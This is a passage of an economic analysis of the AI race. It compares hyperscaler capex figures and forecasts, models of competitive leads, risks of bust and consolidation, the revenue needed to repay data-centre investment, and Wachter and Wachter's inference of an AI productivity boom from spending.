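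Either way, first place changed hands in less than eight months. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, had together received 69% of spending on generative AI. The table leaves out Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate because it builds its models into search, email and office software.

The two labs are also level in ability. Parekh gives both a score of 174, which matches Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic reached that score on 9 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI's best public model. By 17 November, Epoch had reported that a new OpenAI model roughly tied Anthropic's score.

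A lead over OpenAI worth four months of progress lasted about a week because OpenAI's next model was already nearly finished. Comparing public models can therefore exaggerate a lead, or hide one that exists only in unreleased models.

### Three different prizes

Companies in the AI race may be competing for the model market, the cloud computing market, or a one-time advantage from reaching AGI first. The evidence differs for each.

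In **the model market**, a few labs earn most of the revenue, but the leader changes, and none has stayed far enough ahead to make the others give up. This looks like a winner-take-most market in which the leader has to keep competing to hold its position. In a contest with many rounds, the chance to regain the lead gives every lab a reason to keep spending.

The cloud market probably has more durable leaders. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A newcomer needs land, electricity and chips as well as good software. But while demand grows, all three companies can profit without any of them having to beat the others.

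The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology companies lock in customers and protect themselves against the risks of AI, so they gain no matter when the returns arrive. Amazon's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description.

The AGI advantage might be much larger, but there is no direct evidence of how much one company could keep. Graylin reports that SpaceX's share prospectus estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Graylin infers that this must include replacing office workers' wages. Even if the estimate is right, it covers the whole market, not the winner's share. If several labs reached AGI within a few months of each other, competition could pass most of the value to customers.

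The first two prizes leave something for second place, which reduces the reward for winning and so the incentive to spend. Only the third might justify treating the whole future value of AI as a single prize.

### Why present competition doesn't settle the AGI question

All of this evidence comes from a period when rivals could usually catch up and λ_x in Sytsma's model was negative. If AI came to do most AI research by itself, λ_x might turn positive, and past rates of catching up would no longer be a guide to future ones.

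Sytsma's highest value for λ_x, 0.5, rests on three assumptions: automated research makes software progress four times as fast, half of that progress matters for technology as a whole, and the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals imitate it. The last figure is a guess. If it were a tenth, the same calculation would give a λ_x of about 0.2, and a small lead would take more than three years to double from this effect alone, instead of about 16 months.

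Even automated research might not produce a permanent winner. Suppose the leader automates its research four months before its rival does, and this makes progress four times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its lead in ability has quadrupled, but if the rival then follows the same path at the same speed, it is still four months behind.

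The leader wins permanently only if it can use its larger advantage to stop the rival from following. It might buy most of the available chips, or attract so many customers that the rival could no longer pay for research. Investors could pay for that research instead, as they have funded loss-making labs so far, but they might be less willing once the leader's models were 16 months ahead in ability instead of four.

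The best early sign of a single winner would be a lead that gets longer, measured in months, over several generations of models. A widening gap in benchmark scores is weaker evidence, because it could just mean everyone is progressing faster. Other signs would be rivals needing more and more computing power to match the same result, or a leader that stops selling its best models because they are worth more in its own research. Sytsma suggests tracking the feedback loops, including how quickly AI use is spreading, how much income goes into hardware and how much models improve through use.

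By the time a lead shows up in revenue, it might be too late to respond. Sytsma reran the simulations that ended in a 100-fold gap, but let the follower restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer. Strong restrictions prevented the gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. The follower here is a country or bloc that can impose export controls. A company has fewer ways to respond, so it has more reason to spend before it knows whether the lead is permanent.

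### Would a bust leave fewer companies?

A collapse might also concentrate the market. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railroads, unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how American railroads consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, with seven financial groups controlling two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s.

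Railroad consolidation took about 30 years and still left seven groups. By Wheeler's estimate, three companies already control the same share of AI computing power as those groups did of track, without a bust. Track and computing power aren't directly comparable, but the railroads are a better precedent for a few dominant companies than for a single winner.

Large companies have also absorbed AI labs during the boom. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google soon made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important factor in these deals. In a bust, more labs would need a buyer, and the hyperscalers could buy them with income from their other businesses, provided the hyperscalers hadn't borrowed too much.

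A crash's effect on competition would depend on who bought which assets. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects a crash like that of the fibre-optic networks built in the late 1990s, after which utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. An owner without its own lab would have an incentive to rent cheap computing power to anyone, including new AI labs. Princeton CITP expects the benefits of AI to stay concentrated after a bust, but allows that open-weight models, which would remain available even if their developers failed, could spread them more widely.

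A company that expects a bust soon may have less reason to invest beforehand, since it might gain more by outlasting its rivals than by outspending them. It could save its money and buy their data centres at a discount after the bust. The risk is that if the bust came late, or a rival reached AGI first, nothing left to buy might be enough to put the company back in the race.

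## What the firms have spent, and how well it was forecast

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres for AI, all raised their capex sharply in 2026 rather than saving money for a bust. The table gives their capex in billions of dollars. Wachter and Wachter compiled every column but the last. For that column, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the October guidance of every company except Oracle.

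| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in spring | 2026, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 85 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 815 |

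Oracle's last figure is an estimate, because its financial year ends in May. It spent about $35 billion from December 2025 to May 2026 and $28.5 billion in the following three months. Its guidance for the year to May 2027 is $90–95 billion (Holloway, 2026, *Oracle Q1 Results*). If it spends the rest of that evenly over the remaining nine months, its total for the 12 months to November 2026 will be about $85 billion.

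In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their total of $210 billion was 84% higher than a year earlier. For 2027, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase, but neither gave a figure.

### What counts as spending on AI

The results of a model fitted to these figures can vary considerably with how spending is measured. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so half of its "2025" spending in the table took place in 2024, while the forecasts for 2026 are for the calendar year. Wachter and Wachter's quarterly figures imply that the five companies spent about $413 billion in calendar 2025, not $381 billion. On that basis, the spring forecast of $755 billion was for an increase of 83%, not 98%.

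Finance leases cause a larger problem. Under a finance lease, a company pays in instalments to use a building or equipment for most of its useful life, which is much like buying it with borrowed money. Wachter and Wachter give Microsoft's capex for July to September 2025 as $19.4 billion, which is what it paid in cash. Microsoft's headline figure for the quarter was $34.9 billion, because it includes new finance leases. Its headline figures for calendar 2025 total about $118 billion, and its guidance of $170 billion for 2026 uses the same definition. So Microsoft's spending is growing by about 44%, although the table seems to show it more than doubling.

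Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, so it leaves out leases. Including leases, Amazon had already spent about $178 billion by the end of September, and its total for the year will pass $220 billion unless its spending almost halves in the fourth quarter.

Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses, delivery and satellites. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and that share includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

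The table leaves out AI spending by xAI and the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Wachter and Wachter estimate that these companies spent about $41 billion in 2025 and will spend about $95 billion in 2026. Adding CoreWeave's spending doesn't count anything twice, because a hyperscaler that rents from it records the payments as running costs rather than capex. But Applied Digital and Hut 8 lease out data centres in a way that might put the same building in both the owner's capex and the tenant's.

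The next table shows the effect of making these changes one after another. The last row assumes that 30% of Amazon's capex went outside its cloud business in both years, which is roughly the average for the middle two quarters of 2026.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's totals | $381 billion | $755 billion | 98% |
| Calendar years and October guidance | $413 billion | $815 billion | 97% |
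| With Microsoft's finance leases in 2025 too | $448 billion | $815 billion | 82% |
| With xAI and the neoclouds | $489 billion | $910 billion | 86% |
| Without Amazon's spending outside AWS | $449 billion | $844 billion | 88% |

The 2025 spending figure varies by more than a quarter between measures. Growth is above 80% on every measure, but comparing the $381 billion in the first row with the latest $815 billion would give 114%.

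Oracle's customers pay for some of the equipment in its data centres. According to 钛媒体's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元，投资回报具备充分保障*, the company expects to spend a net $70 billion of its own cash in the year to May 2027, and customers' advance payments and timing differences account for another $20–25 billion. Other customers buy the chips themselves and have Oracle install them, so the chips are not counted in its capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment going into Oracle's data centres could cost 1.3 to 2 times its reported capex at the height of the expansion.

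Adding the labs' commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same data centres twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Amazon $100 billion over ten years, and Amazon spends $60 billion on data centres to serve it, the two announcements add up to $160 billion, but only $60 billion of investment takes place. The $900.9 billion of commitments in Anthropic's filing and the roughly $750 billion at OpenAI are mostly promises of this kind and overlap heavily with the hyperscalers' plans.

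A commitment may also take years to result in a finished building. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to $924 billion at the end of September, which is more than four years of capex at its 2026 rate. Deliveries are a better measure of what exists. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, an account of Oracle's September earnings call, reports that the company delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity in one quarter, 73% of what it delivered in the whole previous financial year. Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at its large campus in Abilene, Texas.

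### Railways and telecoms

Wachter and Wachter estimate that investment in telecommunications networks peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP during the late-1990s boom, and that the five companies' capex was 1.2% of GDP in 2025. Including Microsoft's finance leases and using calendar years raises the 2025 figure to about 1.5%. The latest guidance for 2026 comes to 2.6%. The companies' percentages somewhat overstate their investment in the US, because they also build abroad.

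Britain's railway mania was larger relative to the economy. The historian Andrew Odlyzko puts railway investment at about 7% of British GDP in 1847, equivalent to about $2.2 trillion a year in the United States today.

Unlike railway track, AI chips don't last for decades. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital as a whole loses 25% of its value a year. At that rate, about $230 billion of the $815 billion for 2026 only replaces capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. The five companies will then have roughly $1.5 trillion of AI capital at the end of the year.

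Chips may last longer than that. Oracle said that when contracts came up for renewal last summer, the existing customers or their replacements paid 20% more than before, although most of the chips were at least four years old. But that happened during a shortage, and in 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing fast.

### From cash flow to debt

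Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres from what their existing businesses earned. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capex. Fitzgerald reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Chittum reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter, though a fine and the cost of building chips for sale added to Alphabet's shortfall.

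The four companies together still covered their capex for the year, about $640 billion, with cash from their operations. To spend $1 trillion in 2027 without negative free cash flow, they would need around $300 billion a year more from operations.

*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted this shift. It forecast that companies would need more debt than before, with a fast-growing share from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Borrowing had already jumped. The five hyperscalers issued about $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, according to Bank of America, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years.

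Oracle depends the most on outside money. In February 2026 it announced a plan to raise $50 billion by selling bonds and shares, and raised $30 billion of that within days. In June it said it would raise another $40 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). By the end of August it owed $125 billion (凤凰网科技, 2026, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元*), and it had less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger competitors.

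Some borrowing doesn't appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Under Meta's leasing deal in Louisiana and a similar one in Texas, other investors and their lenders provide about $33 billion of the expected $41 billion cost. Alphabet has made more than $70 billion available to back other companies' data-centre and energy projects, much of it as guarantees that will cost Alphabet nothing if those companies pay their debts.

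Lenders have become more cautious. In a November report summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies said the extra interest investors demand on corporate bonds and the price of insurance against default had both risen noticeably. It also saw signs that investors were less willing to finance AI projects.

### Forecasts that were too low

Analysts have underestimated AI spending every year since the boom began. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that the consensus forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 was that capex would grow by about 20% that year. According to Wachter and Wachter's figures, it grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose from $465 billion in October 2025 to $527 billion by December.

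One of the best-known long-range forecasts is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The table's 2026 outcomes still include the companies' guidance for the final quarter.

| Forecast | Amount forecast | Outcome | Too low by |
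|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, start of 2024, for 2024 | $180 billion | $226 billion | 20% |
| Analysts, start of 2025, for 2025 | $271 billion | $381 billion | 29% |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024, for 2026 | $500 billion | $844–957 billion | 41–48% |
| Analysts, October 2025, for 2026 | $465 billion | $815 billion | 43% |
| Analysts, December 2025, for 2026 | $527 billion | $815 billion | 35% |
| Four companies' own guidance, January 2026 | $645 billion | $730 billion | 12% |
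| Wachter and Wachter, spring 2026 | $755 billion | $815 billion | 7% |

Aschenbrenner's forecast covers more than five companies, so its outcome is a range. The lower figure is from the last row of the earlier table. The upper figure is a forecast for nine large American and Chinese companies by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 number for 2026 was about as accurate as the one Wall Street reached 16 months later, though it probably looked extravagant to most investors when he published it. This is weak evidence of skill, because it is a single famous forecast.

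Even the companies underestimated their own spending. Oracle had said it would spend $50 billion in the year to May 2026 but spent $55.7 billion. Companies can revise their plans every quarter, so January guidance may be closer to a minimum than a best guess.

Part of the error comes from rising prices. Meta attributed much of a $10 billion increase in its 2026 guidance to more expensive components. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% because servers were becoming more expensive, parts were scarce and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. If spending doubles while prices rise by 20%, companies get 67% more equipment. A forecaster could therefore predict the number of chips correctly and still underestimate spending by a wide margin.

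The consultancy McKinsey estimated in April 2025 that the world would need $6.7 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, including $5.2 trillion for AI. It is too early to judge the estimate, but it already looks low. If TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is right, nine companies alone will have spent about $2.95 trillion in three years. To stay within $6.7 trillion, they would have to average no more than $1.25 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, less than TrendForce expects in 2027. Their capex includes some things other than data centres, so the actual limit is a little higher.

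### A model whose optimum was far too high

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) has the opposite record. It calculates how much the world should invest in AI, so it isn't strictly a forecast, but people can compare the result with what companies spend.

The model has three connected parts. In the first, investment buys chips and better software, which together determine the effective computing power available for training and running AI. In the second, AI takes over a larger share of the tasks people do as effective computing power grows. The third is a model of the whole economy, in which automation raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips. A single planner chooses how much to consume and invest to maximise people's welfare over time. Expanding too quickly is costly, so the planner doesn't build everything at once.

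Under GATE's default settings, the optimal investment in AI is trillions of dollars immediately, more than ten times what the five companies spent in 2025. A rough calculation makes this result less surprising. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do a tenth of their work, reaching that point a year sooner would be worth about $6 trillion, many times the companies' 2025 capex.

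Real companies have several reasons to spend less than GATE's planner. They can't collect most of the value that AI creates, because much of it would go to customers and to rivals that copied them. They don't know whether enough computing power would automate a tenth of all work, and an investor who gave that a 10% chance would value the extra year at only $0.6 trillion. They also have to borrow the money and repay it on a fixed date. GATE's planner has no competitors, so the model can't be used to estimate how much a race adds to spending.

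Companies invest far too little if the goal is everyone's welfare, which is GATE's benchmark, and too much if the goal is their joint profit, which is the benchmark in the contest models. Both could be true, because extra data centres would benefit customers even if they lowered their owners' profits.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most published forecasts for 2027 are above $1 trillion, but they cover different groups of companies. Gibson (2026) reports on research by the credit-rating agency S&P Global in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The figure in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* is for eight companies rather than the four in its title.

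| Forecaster | Companies covered | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus, from 金融界 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $1.04 trillion |
| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | $1.09 trillion |
| S&P Global, from Gibson | The same five and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, from Telecompaper | The same five and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, from Insider Monkey | Eight companies | about $1.6 trillion |

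The forecasters also disagree about growth. The consensus implies that the four largest companies will spend about 42% more than in 2026, while TrendForce expects a 60% increase for the nine companies it tracks. If the consensus were as far off as it was in December 2025, the four would spend $1.6 trillion. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the race could peak in 2026, or at least pause.

There is much less evidence about spending after 2027. Amodei has predicted that the industry will be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which is close to Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028. In Wachter and Wachter's model, spending after 2030 depends on how many more jumps in AI productivity occur by then. With none, which they give a 25% chance, spending falls steeply and settles at about $440 billion a year, roughly what the companies spent in 2025. One jump raises it to $1.2 trillion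 and two raise it to $3.2 trillion.

### Power, chips and construction

Companies may want to spend more than suppliers can deliver. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $41 billion: $28 billion for chips and other equipment, $11 billion for the facility and $2 billion for its power connection. If all of the $1.09 trillion they forecast for 2027 went to new data centres, it would buy about 27 gigawatts, equivalent to 5% of average US electricity use. Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for 2030 would buy about 195 gigawatts in one year, or 40%. The actual figures would be lower because replacement chips can use existing buildings and power, but new power plants near that scale would still take many years to build.

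Epoch AI studied these limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and found that electricity and chip production were the tightest. It thought single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would be feasible by 2030. For chips, its main concerns were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of that memory.

The shortage can move from one input to another. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its capex guidance for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Demand still exceeded Microsoft's supply, so it would be wrong to model the cut as a loss of enthusiasm.

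Local permits and fuel supply can also hold up a project. In September, Oracle was still applying for an air permit for a site in New Mexico, and Bloomberg had reported that a gas pipeline for the site was behind schedule. Oracle said that neither this site nor one in Wisconsin would affect its guidance for the financial year, partly because it was building in many places.

A physical limit on construction doesn't cap spending, because buyers can bid up prices. Suppose suppliers can deliver only 20 gigawatts of data centres next year, at a total cost of $820 billion. If competition for chips raises equipment prices by 25%, companies will pay $960 billion for the same 20 gigawatts. One company can still get more capacity by paying earlier or paying more, but that leaves less for the others.

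## What the spending implies about firms' beliefs

Companies don't publish the forecasts behind their data centres. But if they build only what they expect to pay off, we can infer their expectations from their spending. Economists call this revealed preference. In the simplest version, we treat AI as an ordinary business with no prize to win, and calculate how much revenue would repay the investment.

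### The revenue that would repay the investment

Each year, revenue has to cover the cost of running the data centres and the user cost of the capital in them, so

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + required return × capital in use.

William Gildea and Azeem Azhar published a careful estimate in the newsletter Exponential View in October 2026, and Edward Conard reports its main parts. Gildea and Azhar count only spending on AI, which they put at $560 billion in 2026, and leave out unfinished data centres, which can't earn anything yet. In their high-investment case, companies have $3.5 trillion of AI capital in use in 2030.

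| Yearly cost in 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | $555 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings, plus operating costs | $216 billion |
| 15% return on $3.5 trillion | $525 billion |
| Required revenue | about $1.3 trillion |

That is 7.4 times what AI infrastructure earns now, so revenue would have to grow by 59% a year. Conard also reports recent annual growth of 37% at Amazon's cloud business, 43% at Microsoft's and 82% at Google's. Those figures include ordinary cloud computing, so they probably understate the growth of AI revenue, and the target is demanding but not absurd. The companies that rent the computing power need a margin too, so final customers would have to pay more than $1.3 trillion a year. Gross margins of 30–50% would require them to spend $1.9–2.6 trillion.

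Goldman Sachs lists the economic life of AI chips among the most critical assumptions in estimates of how much capital AI needs. A chip's economic life can end well before it breaks, if newer chips do the same work so cheaply that running the old one loses money. Gildea and Azhar assume a life of 5–6 years. The next table shows results for different lifespans, assuming owners replace chips as needed to keep the same amount of capital in use. It also includes an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh, recalculated from assumptions that the economist Hanno Lustig sets out.

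| Chip life | Gildea and Azhar, revenue needed in 2030 | Van Nieuwerburgh, revenue needed in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.8 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| 4 years | $1.5 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.25 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 8 years | $1.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

Cutting the life of a chip from six years to three raises the required revenue by about 40% in the first estimate and 60% in the second.

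Van Nieuwerburgh's baseline is $3.7 trillion of revenue, or 9.2% of projected US GDP. It is much higher than Gildea and Azhar's estimate partly because it covers $9.6 trillion of capital, and partly because it assumes that operating costs take half of all revenue, compared with at most 17% in theirs. With a 17% share, Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would fall to about $2.2 trillion, so the disagreement over operating costs matters about as much as the disagreement over how much companies will build.

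Other widely quoted figures measure different things. *AI's $1.5T Question*, from an investor's newsletter, doubles Nvidia's projected annual data-centre sales to include the rest of the data centre, then doubles the result to allow for a 50% margin. The resulting $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capex must earn over its whole life, not each year. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*, the consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Bain expected data-centre investment of a little over $500 billion a year by 2030, which companies have already passed.

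Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo doubts that customers can pay. He points out that analysts who cover technology companies expect the sector's operating cash flow to more than double to about $2.4 trillion by 2028, while those who cover its customers expect much smaller gains. Sløk concludes that the two groups can't both be right. They could be, though, if customers paid for AI out of savings on wages, since a company that spends $1 billion less on salaries and $1 billion more on AI has the same cash flow as before.

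A company hoping for a prize could also build without expecting the full required revenue. If the industry expected $1 trillion in revenue in 2030 instead of the required $1.3 trillion, a 10% chance each year of winning a $3 trillion prize would make up the difference.

### Inferring a jump in productivity

Wachter and Wachter go a step further and ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense. Their model has two sectors, AI and everything else. Each sector's yearly output is

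Y = z^(1−α) · K^α,

where K is its capital, z is its productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, which they set at one third. This is a Cobb–Douglas production function. If z and K both double, so does output, but if only K doubles, output rises by just 26%.

In the AI sector, productivity can jump. Each year there is a probability p of a boom that multiplies z by e^ξ, and companies have to choose next year's capital before they know whether the boom will happen. Without a boom, another dollar of capital adds α(z/K)^(1−α) to output. With one, it adds e^((1−α)ξ) times as much. The expected marginal product is therefore

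α(z/K)^(1−α) · Ω(p), where Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p·e^((1−α)ξ).

Wachter and Wachter call Ω the boom option value, though here it has nothing to do with a right to wait. It equals 1 when there is no chance of a boom. Companies build until the expected marginal product equals the user cost, r + δ, which gives an optimal capital stock of

K* = z · [αΩ(p) / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)).

Companies respond to a boom twice, first when they expect it and again when it arrives. If they expect a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold boom, Ω rises to about 1.47 and they want 78% more capital. If the boom arrives, z rises 2.7-fold, and so does the capital they want at any given Ω. The user cost cancels out when we compare the optimal stock before and after. We can therefore infer the size of the boom from the growth of capital without knowing what return companies require, as long as that return hasn't changed.

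To estimate ξ, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion the five largest companies spent in 2022 only replaced capital that had worn out. At 25% depreciation, the companies then had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, including Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for the last year. Suppose that the boom came just before 2024 and that companies adjusted at once. Their spending then consists of:

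- $155 billion to replace the old capital that wore out in the first year;
- $1,047 billion to expand the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion;
- $1,250 billion to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

Only a 2.69-fold expansion makes these add up to $2,452 billion, so e^ξ is 2.69 and ξ is 0.99.

Using the October guidance for 2026 instead of the spring forecast changes the estimate only to 2.74. The estimate falls to 2.2 if AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, because buildings last much longer than chips. Accounting for the timing of the spending raises the estimate, since companies did most of it late in the period and less of the capital will have worn out. Adding up the capex year by year puts capital at $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, which is 3.5 times the starting level. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give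 a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for late adjustment.

The estimate covers only the AI sector, though it is easy to misread as a claim about the whole economy, as Jessica Wachter complained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). In this model, 2.7-fold productivity means that each worker in the sector can do the work of 2.7. Total factor productivity, the more common measure, is how much more a company produces with the same workers and capital, and by that measure the gain is 93%. If capital received 80% of the AI sector's output instead of a third, the same capex would imply a total factor productivity gain of only 22%. An 80% share would suit data centres, where depreciation and returns make up most of the cost, better than it would suit labs with large staffs.

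### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then consider further booms of the same size. They assign a 50% chance of a boom to each of 2029 and 2030, mainly because 50% is the most uncertain forecast possible. They limit the high probability to two years because, at a required return of 15%, a permanent chance above about 9% a year would make the AI sector's value infinite.

| Further booms | Probability | AI productivity, compared with before the first boom | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP |
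|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% |

The probability-weighted average increase is 26%. Even the moderate scenario is far above the estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years based on which tasks AI can do. Jessica Wachter compares the moderate scenario's yearly effect to that of the 1990s information technology boom. But if capital's share of AI output were 80%, the moderate scenario would add only about 2% to GDP, because the AI sector would produce less output for the same amount of capital.

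The paper gives two figures for the singularity scenario: 58 percentage points by 2030 in the abstract and about 40 in the introduction. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from timing. They assume that companies close a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year, so many of the extra data centres would still be unbuilt in 2030. On that assumption, their equations give an addition of about 40% in 2030 and 58% once companies have finished building.

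Comparing the scenarios with executives' forecasts also requires a price for computing capacity. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion a gigawatt, so the $12.8 trillion of capital in the singularity scenario would buy about 1,000 gigawatts, which they note roughly matches Elon Musk's predictions. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion a gigawatt, the same capital would buy only about 310.

### Stock prices and interest rates

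For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a boom from stock prices. In May 2026, the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1% of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by the other 7% a year. A boom that raises productivity by 169% produces average growth of 7% if it has about a 4% chance each year.

This method is rough because it applies the growth rate of the whole stock market to the AI sector. If investors expect other industries to grow more slowly, they must expect the AI sector to grow faster than 7%, and booms must be more likely. Share buybacks lower both estimates, because they let dividends per share grow faster than companies' total payouts. If dividends and buybacks together came to 3% of share prices, expected payout growth would be 5% and the chance of a boom 3%.

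The average long-term growth rate of about 7% a year in the abstract is also for the AI sector. The whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of about 30% to GDP by 2050.

Faster growth should raise interest rates, since people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. With moderately cautious investors, the safe interest rate rises by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the scenario. The equity premium, the extra return investors require on shares, also rises, because shares would pay off most in a boom, when people need the money least. With the AI sector at its size after 2030, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of about 3 points is for an economy made up entirely of AI.

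Government bond yields might rise less than the safe rate does in the model. If AI added 2 percentage points to annual growth for 30 years, US government debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, other things being equal, and investors would worry less about default. Wachter and Wachter think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in yields.

Higher required returns also affect the original inference, which holds them fixed. The largest increases in the safe rate and the equity premium add up to 3.7 percentage points. If companies building data centres already had to earn that much more, it would take a 3.1-fold boom to justify what they have spent.

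### Other explanations for the same spending

Wang and Chen point out that any test of whether a stock price is too high is also a test of the model used to value the stock. Inferring beliefs from capex has the same problem. If the inferred boom looks implausibly large, managers may be expecting too much from AI, or the model used to infer their beliefs may be wrong.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested has an NPV of zero. If companies expect to earn monopoly profits, they will hold back capacity to keep prices high, so the same capex implies that they expect a larger boom. In this respect, the estimate of 2.7 is a lower bound on the productivity gain that managers expect. It may still be well above the true gain if managers are too optimistic, as they were at telecoms companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The slides therefore call the estimate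 both a lower bound and an upper bound.

Wachter and Wachter's method also assumes that companies don't respond to their rivals. In the first section's example, adding a second cloud company raised total capital from $100 billion to $225 billion, although the technology was no better. Someone using the method would interpret the increase as a 2.25-fold boom.

They acknowledge that a winner-take-all race could inflate capex, and repeat the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, with Meta at 2.5, Alphabet at 3.1 and Microsoft at 3.6. These results don't rule out a large effect from rivalry, because each company may still be spending partly to take business from the others. Oracle's figure is also high partly because it spent so little in 2022.

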